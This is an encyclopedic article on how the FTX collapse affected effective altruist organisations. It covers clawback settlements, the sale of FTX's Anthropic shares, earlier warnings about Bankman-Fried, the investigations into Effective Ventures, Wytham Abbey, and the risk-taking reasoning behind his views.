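Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made the largest known repayment by an effective altruist group. In November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement under which EV's American charity would pay more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The following month, EV's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* gave the total as $26,786,503.

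Effective Ventures (EV) comprised two charities, and both paid money back to the FTX bankruptcy estate. The American charity paid $22.54 million and the British one paid $4,246,503, which together equal everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Britain's charity regulator later reported only the British payment, which caused some confusion. Habryka asked on the EA Forum why the sum was so much smaller than EV's total, and a commenter confirmed that the regulator had looked only at the British charity.

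The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money. A commenter on Habryka's thread thought the charity had much better defences for the 2018 payments, which were made more than four years before FTX filed for bankruptcy, when Alameda may well have been solvent. The settlement fits the pattern in the table. EV returned all the money it received in 2022, and the American charity returned about 89% of what FTX had given it in total.

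Most of the American charity's money was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. According to the court papers, suing the many smaller groups that EV had passed money to would have cost more than it was worth.

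Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not pay for the settlement. All the money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If so, the movement's largest surviving donor in effect paid retroactively for part of FTX's giving.

EV announced in the same statement that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become separate legal entities over the next one or two years. It said that sharing a legal entity had made projects easier to start, but that the events of the past year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer.

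### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had already spent its grants. Its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), received about $4 million for it between March and October 2022. FTX also put up a $1 million deposit towards a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone was buying and later turned into a conference venue. Lightcone completed the purchase on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. The deposit was due back to FTX around then, but according to Habryka, everyone he knew at FTX had gone and the money stayed with the company handling the sale.

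The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation as defendants, and fraudulent transfer under section 548 as one of the grounds. According to Habryka, only the $1 million deposit was for the hotel, and the grants had mostly paid for LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and shared offices. Some press reports, such as Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, treated the whole sum as money for the hotel.

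Before the suit, Lightcone had offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and reserves. The estate refused and made no counter-offer. It also complained that its letters in 2023 had gone unanswered. Habryka admitted ignoring some of them on the advice of every lawyer he had interviewed. He later thought this was a mistake, and wrote that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour. He had asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but it declined.

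The two sides settled for $1.7 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes this as around half of what FTX had given, though it is about 43% of the $4 million. Legal fees took another 15%. By resisting, Lightcone paid a much smaller share than EV had, but the dispute took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of his Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the $1.7 million as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld totalled $1.29 million. Open Philanthropy had by then stopped funding Lightcone, so the settlement halved the support Lightcone could expect from the last of its three main funders.

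### Other grantees

Grantees that still had the money found it much easier to give back. In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had spent little of the grant and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It set the money aside until it could tell how to return it responsibly, and in 2024 it paid the estate the full sum less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, says it also returned all its FTX money through a settlement.

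Stanford University told Fortune (2023) that it would return all its gifts from FTX, which the estate put at about $5.5 million. The gifts were mainly for preventing and studying pandemics. The estate had mentioned them in a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school.

GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX's money through an intermediary, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in return the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the money.

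The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had received at least $6.5 million from FTX. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the centre's records of payments, contracts and communications with FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The two sides had spoken by telephone in August and exchanged emails in early October, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The estate told the court that CAIS had rejected its requests, PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

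The motion asked for documents and did not demand repayment. CAIS received all the money within the two-year period, and possibly some in the last 90 days, so the estate would have had a strong claim to at least part of it. The outcome of the inquiry does not seem to be public.

Individual researchers had less to fear from a lawsuit, because suing someone over $20,000 would probably have cost the estate more than it recovered. But many could not be sure of this at the time. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters' reporting (ABI, 2023) describes university researchers trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

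### The deadline of November 2024

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring clawback suits in the United States. It does not appear to have obtained an extension, so the deadline passed in November 2024. After that, it could not bring new clawback suits against American grantees unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not extend it. Suits already under way could continue, and existing settlements remained binding.

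Grantees elsewhere could be less certain, because the estate might in theory bring a claim under another country's law, with that country's time limit. In New Zealand, for example, the limit can be six years, so a 2022 grant could be open to a claim until 2028. But New Zealand law gives recipients better defences, and the estate would have to hire local lawyers, so the risk for a small grant is probably negligible. Someone with a large grant might still want legal advice.

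FTX's main company in the Bahamas also went through a separate liquidation there. The *Global Settlement Agreement* (2024), which needed approval from courts in both countries, committed the American estate and the Bahamian liquidators to support each other's proceedings and cooperate in recovering assets. The American deadline did not by itself end any claims the liquidators had under Bahamian law.

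The deadline also applied only to the estate, not to customers suing on their own behalf. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay FTX customers $54 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). An accounting firm agreed to pay almost $11.8 million, and the former basketball player Udonis Haslem, an alleged promoter, agreed to pay $420,000. These defendants had worked for FTX or allegedly promoted it, unlike charities that had only received its money.

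### The sale of the Anthropic shares

The estate recovered far more from the $500 million that FTX had invested in Anthropic, without suing anyone. By early 2024 the stake was about 7.8% of the company. ABI reported that a judge approved its sale that February, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected.

The estate made its first sale in March 2024, selling 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer, the Abu Dhabi investment company ATIC, paid about $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, a fund tied to the Abu Dhabi government. Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought about $100 million worth. The estate later sold its remaining 15 million shares at $30 each for just over $452 million, according to Patrick's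 *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The largest buyer in that sale was G Squared, a venture capital firm.

The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The charity repayments described above total about $36 million, counting only those whose amounts are known. Returned grants therefore added little to what creditors received, although some were large enough to threaten the charities that had to repay them.

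The price implied that Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. The company's value has since risen many times over, and creditors often call the sale a costly mistake. A 7.8% stake would be worth $7.8 billion for every $100 billion of Anthropic's current value. But the estate's percentage would have shrunk because Anthropic has issued many new shares since the sale, and nobody can reliably estimate what creditors missed without knowing the extent of this dilution. Even a stake diluted by half would be worth $3.9 billion for every $100 billion, nearly three times what the estate received.

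The estate's managers could not have known this in 2024. Their job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year, and keeping a large holding in a young private company would have meant gambling with those people's money, much as Bankman-Fried had done. Still, some customers would have preferred the shares to the cash, and the sale did not give them that choice.

### What creditors got back

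The bankruptcy court approved the repayment plan in October 2024 in its *Order confirming Chapter 11 plan*. The plan gave customers' claims priority, which settled a dispute over whether the deposits had always belonged to them. A Longterm Wiki article put the money available at between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, more than the first estimates of what FTX owed. In most large bankruptcies, unsecured creditors recover only part of their money.

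In August 2024 a judge ordered FTX and Alameda to pay $12.7 billion, made up of $8.7 billion in restitution and $4 billion in forfeited profits, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024). The order ended a lawsuit by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator. The settlement was part of the bankruptcy plan, so the $12.7 billion overlaps with the other total and should not be added to it.

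Many customers dispute that they got their money back. The court set each claim at its dollar value on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were near their lowest for two years. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of a little under $17,000. By the time the court approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000, so the full claim with interest would not buy back half a bitcoin. Customers who had deposited dollars did much better.

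Creditors also complained about the price of some sales. According to *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (Rowe, 2024), the estate sold about two-thirds of its Solana, a cryptocurrency, at $64 a token when the market price was around $177. The sale raised up to $1.9 billion for tokens worth more than $5 billion at the market price. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the buyers could not resell the tokens freely for years, and it would have been hard to sell that many at full price anyway.

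### Whether grantees should return money anyway

ARC believed that its grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". The moral case for returning such grants is that Bankman-Fried had no right to give away the money, so a recipient who learned this should return it, as should someone who unknowingly received a stolen bicycle. On this view, the duty applies however useful the charity's work is, and even if the estate could not win in court.

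The analogy works best when the recipient still has the money. ARC thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent it and were unlikely to raise more, especially if they had spent it on projects they would not have started without FTX. Such a group can repay only by using other donors' money or cutting its current work. In Lightcone's settlement, Tallinn's money went to FTX's creditors, and Lightcone will receive less from him for years as a result.

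Some grantees compared themselves with FTX's cleaners, whom nobody expected to return their wages. But FTX received work from its cleaners in exchange for their pay, and it received nothing from grantees that it could have used to repay customers. A researcher living on a grant falls somewhere in between, having worked in good faith for months and spent the money on rent. A researcher who returns a grant also bears the whole loss, whereas a charity can return money without the loss falling on any one person.

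*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes a $33,000 research grant of which its author had about $6,000 left when the legal deadline passed. The author decided that keeping the remainder was indefensible and that it was too late to earn it by doing more work. People can trade and cooperate easily only because they trust one another not to keep stolen property, so the harm from keeping the money goes beyond the $6,000. The author considered paying the estate or giving the money to another charity, and urged others with unspent grants to do the same.

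A grantee who gives FTX money to another charity no longer profits from the fraud, but the victims get nothing. One recipient of a small FTX grant gave all of it to charities working on global poverty, which was generous but did not repay the victims. Paying the money to FTX's bankruptcy estate compensates creditors, though some of it may go on legal costs.

The prospect of full repayment seemed to weaken the case for returning anything. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Expects to Return All Customer Money; Clawbacks May Go Away* (2024) preserves a forum post from February 2024 that expressed the hope that clawbacks might end, but the estate sued Lightcone three months later. ARC had said that it might change its decision if customers were unexpectedly made whole, but it returned the money anyway. That seems reasonable, because customers who had held cryptocurrency were still far worse off than if FTX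 had kept their coins.

Habryka argued that the law is unfair to non-profits. He noted that several judges had ruled reluctantly against charities and called for reform, and he suggested extending the 1998 donation law to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the law does not protect gifts when the donor intended to defraud creditors. A shorter look-back period would not have helped much either unless it was very short, since all of Lightcone's payments came within about seven months, and a very short period would let the owner of a failing company give its remaining money to favourite causes and leave creditors with nothing. The commenter also pointed out that Lightcone had at least got some charitable work out of the grants, whereas FTX's customers had got nothing from them.

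## Warnings about Bankman-Fried, and the inquiries of 2023 to 2025

Several effective altruist leaders heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018, a year before he founded FTX. Repaying FTX's creditors did not settle whether effective altruist leaders should have trusted him.

### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay planned to donate half of Alameda's profits, and almost all the early staff came from the effective altruism movement. Luke Ding invested $6 million early on, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm about $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes in detail what followed, based on documents and interviews with seven people.

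Within months, many of Bankman-Fried's colleagues wanted him out. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers, and he did not separate the firm's operating money from its trading money. Another colleague said he took dangerous shortcuts and hid them. Early executives believed he had agreed to keep only 40% of the firm, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as its sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

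In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting in Alameda's Berkeley office. They offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he stayed on as chief executive. In a document, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that his colleagues did not trust him to meet investors alone. He walked out without answering and refused the next day. The four resigned, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on the job.

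Those who left had different reasons. A popular version, based on Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite*, is that they quit because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors that Alameda had mislaid $4 million. One participant, commenting under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), looked up the agenda for the April meeting and found no mention of the missing money. The dispute seems to have been about both bad management and dishonesty. The complaints about honesty look more important in hindsight, because deceiving lenders and investors later became part of the fraud.

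### Who heard the complaints

Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the April meeting and the months after it. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations that year and took no action. Semafor disclosed that Bankman-Fried was one of its investors.

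Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019. MacAskill later said that a staff member had suggested Bankman-Fried leave, partly because the Centre by then employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him, and that he stepped down when the Centre began reforming its board.

Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time running the Centre, which may be why they treated the dispute as one person's word against another's. Bouscal found this unreasonable because, by her account, every other long-standing effective altruist involved had left Alameda over the same concerns. Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018.

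MacAskill denied this in a Clearer Thinking interview, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024). He said he did not remember threatening anyone and had since contacted the person concerned. According to him, that person agreed the conversation had been tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate them. MacAskill also remembered the conversation being about something other than Alameda. Neither account comes directly from Mac Aulay, so it is hard to choose between them.

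MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions for TIME's March 2023 report, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond, and the Centre did not explain why Bankman-Fried had left its board.

### MacAskill's explanation

In April 2024, MacAskill said he had been in touch mainly with people who had left Alameda. He remembered them describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and likely to double down rather than accept a lower return. They also expected Alameda to fail, and MacAskill believed them. When Alameda and FTX made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, MacAskill concluded that the critics had misjudged him or that he had matured.

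The critics' behaviour encouraged this view. The investor most closely involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda and told MacAskill there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the Centre's board. By 2022, people with past grievances against Bankman-Fried were trading on FTX, advising the Future Fund or taking its grants. One kept most of his life savings on the exchange. MacAskill showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

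One commenter noticed that the complaints MacAskill remembered were mostly about competence, whereas TIME's sources said they had also warned him about dishonesty. Another argued that the critics' return to FTX proved little, because good relations with FTX brought grants and jobs. That objection is fair for people who took grants, but it does not explain why someone would leave his life savings on an exchange he distrusted.

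### Knowing, doubting and promoting

Critics have accused the movement's leaders of knowing about the fraud, ignoring reasons to doubt Bankman-Fried, and promoting him anyway. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

There is no public evidence that any of the leaders knew about the fraud. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had warned of specific crimes or foreseen anything on that scale. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, so people who left Alameda in April 2018 could not have seen it.

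The movement's leaders had reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's character. A senior member of the movement told TIME that MacAskill and Beckstead both had significant evidence that he was "not ethically good". His later success disproved only his critics' prediction that Alameda would fail, though by 2022 it seemed to have proved them wrong altogether. The profits of 2021 were not evidence that he had been honest in 2018, because a person can mislead investors and still grow rich.

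MacAskill promoted Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 interview he described himself as "remarkably aligned with Sam". That year he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" When MacAskill published a book in August 2022, Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for it at an expensive New York restaurant. By TIME's count, the Future Fund gave about $33 million to three organisations connected to MacAskill, including $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he was on the advisory board.

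MacAskill had also publicly praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Toyota Corolla, as an honest sign that he meant to give his money away. MacAskill had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine others. Nishad Singh told him that the complex was almost the only suitable place on the island for staff moving from America, and MacAskill believed him. He has since written that he hates having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation.

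Beckstead put his reputation behind Bankman-Fried by running his foundation. TIME gave no comparable example for Karnofsky, so the case against him is mainly that he heard the warnings.

### Whether it matters that investors missed the fraud

Defenders often point out that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, had invested in FTX. A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* argued that anyone who foresaw the collapse could have made a fortune from it, and that it was unfair to expect a charitable fund's advisers to do better than the market. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on its customers within the year at 1.3%.

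The defence is persuasive about the fraud itself, because FTX hid Alameda's borrowing from people with far more financial expertise than a charity's trustees. Semafor also set out the argument that uncovering fraud is the job of regulators, police and journalists.

But the movement's leaders had information that most investors did not. Another commenter replied that MacAskill and the Future Fund's team knew Bankman-Fried personally and knew the people around him. At least one person in the movement was more worried than the forecasters. In November 2021 he put the yearly risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10%, though he was thinking of hacking and bad investments, not fraud. He told someone about several of his concerns, but that person later forgot most of them. By March 2022 he had lowered his estimate to 5%. He later said he had been reassured partly by Sequoia's investment and FTX's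 audit.

Some of the confidence in FTX therefore came from other people's confidence in it. MacAskill trusted FTX more because Alameda's former staff had come to view it more favourably, and some people with doubts were reassured because investors had put money in. Those investors may have checked FTX less thoroughly than people assumed. MacAskill now thinks venture capitalists are poor at detecting fraud because finding it is often not in their interest.

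Investors also have less to lose than charities if a founder turns out to be dishonest. A venture capital fund that puts 2% of its money into each of 50 companies loses only 2% if one is a fraud, and a single success elsewhere can easily cover that. The fund can therefore reasonably back a founder it does not entirely trust. A movement that vouches for the same founder puts the reputations of all its organisations at risk. Those organisations were not consulted about the risk and cannot spread it across 50 founders.

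A movement that lends its name to a donor needs a higher standard than an investor does, although a higher standard would probably not have exposed the fraud. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, doubts that even the stricter checks Effective Ventures has used since FTX would have caught it without an expert financial audit. But leaders could have decided not to vouch for Bankman-Fried without an audit. MacAskill has also said that knowing FTX had no functioning board, finance chief or risk department would have helped a great deal. People running or advising a foundation that depended on FTX could have asked about that. If leaders had accepted the grants but said less about the donor, the fraud would probably still have happened, but it would have done the movement less harm.

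### The law firm's investigation

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate the charity's relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that brought the case against Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and finished in September 2023.

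Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including staff, trustees and project leaders, knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023) added that this fitted the trial testimony of Ellison, Wang and Singh, who said only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

Effective Ventures announced the result of the investigation in December 2023 but did not publish the report. It said publication could expose people who had spoken in confidence and end the legal protection of its communications with lawyers. Zach Robinson, who ran the American charity, later wrote that the investigation's aims were to prepare for possible lawsuits, show the British regulator that Effective Ventures was acting, and learn whether anyone should lose a position of influence. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000.

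Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee, thought this was not enough. She had resigned over disagreements about how the board and other leaders acted before and after the collapse. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* (2024) quotes her call for an outside investigation into the movement's mistakes over FTX, with public results. Most of the critics wanted to know what the leaders had done with the warnings of 2018, but the published finding covered only knowledge of the crime.

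Robinson opposed a second investigation. He argued that much had already come out in court and in the press, and that the people who knew more had little reason to cooperate. An investigator who promised them anonymity could not publish enough detail to restore trust. He also thought outsiders would not believe an investigator from the movement, and an investigator from outside would struggle to understand the movement.

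These are real obstacles to a new investigation, but they do less to justify how little came out of the first. Effective Ventures could have announced a list of questions at the start, told witnesses that it would publish the answers, and had Mintz state its confidence in each answer without naming its sources. By late 2023 it was too late to change what witnesses had been told.

In November and December 2022 the charity required central approval for anything its staff or trustees said in public about FTX, and it relaxed the rule only gradually. By March 2023 MacAskill had a post ready, but Mintz strongly opposed publishing it, fearing it would influence witnesses. Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits, but he believes it reduced trust in the movement's leaders.

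### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The British charity reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX's money. The Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. According to Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023), the Commission stressed at that stage that it had no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees.

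The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reported on 22 May that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set FTX's money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency in case handling it counted as money laundering.

The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before then. While they were trustees, Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill advised the Future Fund, so it was not always clear whom they were acting for. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them consistently, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any conflict over FTX's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

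Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing, which is fair as regards the charity's assets and governance, the subjects of the inquiry. The Commission's report does not mention the warnings of 2018, so it does not clear the leaders of having ignored them.

### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Robinson described the charities more harshly than the regulator did. Before the collapse, Effective Ventures housed about a dozen projects with combined budgets of more than $100 million, but neither its British nor its American charity had a chief executive. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July. Some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on general funds that nobody had allocated to them.

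Both charities then appointed chief executives, hired lawyers and experienced finance staff, and tightened their rules on conflicts of interest. By October 2024 everyone who had sat on either board at the time of the collapse had left. Beckstead and MacAskill, who could not take part in discussions of FTX, resigned during the Commission's inquiry.

The boards still decided to close the charities once every project had left. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They shared legal risks, and those that never dealt with the public had to accept the same limits on speaking as those that did. Robinson expected independence to be harder for the smaller projects, which would have to run their own finances and administration.

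Several projects had become independent by October 2024, but the process took longer than the charities had hoped. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that the British charity now expects to wind down "in 2026 or beyond". The charity's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025.

Even when legally separate, the projects remain financially dependent if the same donor still pays for most of them. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought many organisations had become more centralised around Open Philanthropy since the collapse, even as the movement talked about decentralising.

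### Wytham Abbey

In December 2022, weeks after FTX failed, a social media post drew attention to Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor near Oxford that Effective Ventures had bought that April. The charity wanted it for conferences and workshops, and Open Philanthropy had given £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it. None of the money came from FTX, but many effective altruists were shocked that a movement known for careful giving had bought what critics called a castle.

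The Open Philanthropy officer responsible for the grant defended it in a reply to *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey* (2022). Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved in or interested in longtermist work, and many said that events where they met experienced people had strongly influenced them. She argued that owning a venue would make such events easier to hold and might save on rent. She had estimated the real cost in the low millions because the charity could resell the house.

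She was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, so she had assessed a very large grant to a charity she helped govern. One commenter with long experience of non-profits was astonished that Open Philanthropy had not given the assessment to someone else. Another considered the conflict mild, because she gained nothing personally and seemed to be on the board to represent the funder. Both could be right, but using a second assessor would have taken little effort and spared Open Philanthropy the criticism.

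In 2024 Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell Wytham Abbey. Max Daniel, who reviewed the project, explained in a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that the benefits no longer justified the running costs. The benefits would easily have justified them under the standard Open Philanthropy used before November 2022, when more money seemed to be available. FTX's promises had therefore helped make the purchase look reasonable, even though FTX paid for none of it. Daniel ranked bad publicity among his ten most important considerations, but not in the top three.

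Habryka suspected that publicity had mattered more. He warned that the house would probably stand empty for years or sell at a large loss, and he thought it wrong for effective altruists to make such decisions for the sake of appearances. By contrast, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wished he had objected to the grant at the start, because the "effective altruist castle" had harmed the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it.

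The sale went through on 11 November 2025 for £5.95 million, about a third of Open Philanthropy's grant, although some of the grant had paid for renovation and events. The house was reportedly listed at £15 million before the charity bought it. If the charity paid close to that, it lost about £9 million on the building alone, far more than the officer had expected.

### The Future of Life Institute's offer to a Swedish newspaper

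In January 2023 the Future of Life Institute faced a scandal over a grant it had not paid. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation and publication, had used a public records request to obtain a letter from the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. The letter, from August 2022, confirmed a $100,000 grant to a foundation that the online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up. According to VICE World News, the newspaper had published antisemitic articles and Holocaust revisionism, and one of its editors had urged readers to support a neo-Nazi group.

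The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) says the institute condemns Nya Dagbladet's views and had not known about them. It had taken the newspaper for a small right-of-centre publication that was unusual in Sweden for opposing nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. The institute discovered the newspaper's views through further checks and rejected the application in November 2022. Expo first contacted the institute on 15 December, so by this account the rejection came before any journalist asked about the grant.

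The institute called the letter a non-binding statement of intent, but the newspaper could show it to the Swedish authorities as proof of funding. The institute had sent the letter before its most thorough checks, following its usual process of telling applicants that it intended to fund them and then investigating them further.

Journalists also asked about Tegmark's brother, who had written for Nya Dagbladet and whose podcast appeared on its website. The institute replied that the newspaper had never paid him and that the grant included no money for him. According to the institute, he said he was shocked by what had emerged and would have nothing more to do with the newspaper. The institute promised to find out more about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before telling them to expect a grant.

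## Whether effective altruist ideas contributed to the fraud

Some critics think Bankman-Fried stole from his customers partly because he took effective altruism seriously. They reason that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should choose whatever has the highest expected value. People who spend money on themselves soon run out of things worth buying, but a donor can always find someone else to help, so a second billion dollars does about as much good as the first. Such a donor should accept gambles that would be foolish for anyone else. And if only results matter, taking customers' deposits is wrong only when it is likely to do more harm than good, so a donor who expects to do enormous good with the money can easily justify taking it.

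Bankman-Fried defended the part about risk in public for years. The evidence that he also excused theft this way comes mainly from other people.

### His case for taking risks

*A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) collects several of Bankman-Fried's statements. In a Twitter thread from December 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and being offered a bet that paid 10,000 times the stake but won only 10% of the time. Under a standard rule for sizing bets, he would risk about $10,000. He wrote that he would probably risk $50,000 because the value he placed on extra money was "closer to linear". He meant that his last dollar was worth nearly as much to him as his first.

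In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Bankman-Fried argued that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". He thought donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it, and concluded that he should try to "hit home runs". He had reasoned the same way about FTX, which he gave a 20% chance of any success. That made him the most optimistic person at Alameda, and he went ahead because the largest exchanges earned billions a year.

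The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, largely agreed. He said a donor should "kind of want to just be risk neutral", valuing a 50% chance of $2 the same as a certain $1. He argued that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone keeping the money, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

Starting a company that will probably fail is not reckless if its backers know the odds. But Bankman-Fried saw that his reasoning could lead to failure as well as success. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2022, he predicted that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

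### Double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Bankman-Fried on this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, recorded in January 2022 and released in March. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", someone who judges actions only by the total happiness they produce. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

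Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other, and asked how anyone could really know the odds, but then accepted "the pure hypothetical". When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Haghani and White quote him as answering "yeah" to the game, but in the official transcript he neither plainly says yes nor refuses to play.

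The same game played with money shows what he was defending. Suppose a player starts with $100 and stakes everything ten times in a row. Each round has a 51% chance of doubling the money, so it multiplies the average result by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is $100 × 1.02¹⁰, or about $122. But the player has to win every round to keep anything, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12%, or one in 840. A player who does so ends up with $102,400, and that outcome accounts for the whole average. With more rounds, the average keeps rising while the chance of having anything left shrinks towards zero.

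In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a rule for sizing repeated bets. *The Kelly Criterion* describes it as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, a bettor following the rule stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money, which is only 2% when p is 51%.

| Ten bets at 51%, starting with $100 | Average result | Median result | Best result | Chance of losing everything |
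|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything each time | $122 | $0 | $102,400 | 99.88% |
| Stake 2% each time (Kelly) | $100.40 | $99.80 | $122 | None |

The Kelly bettor's wealth barely changes in ten rounds because the advantage on each bet is so small, and the growth becomes noticeable only after thousands of bets. The rule never allows staking everything at these odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no gain can make up for that. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who regularly stakes much more.

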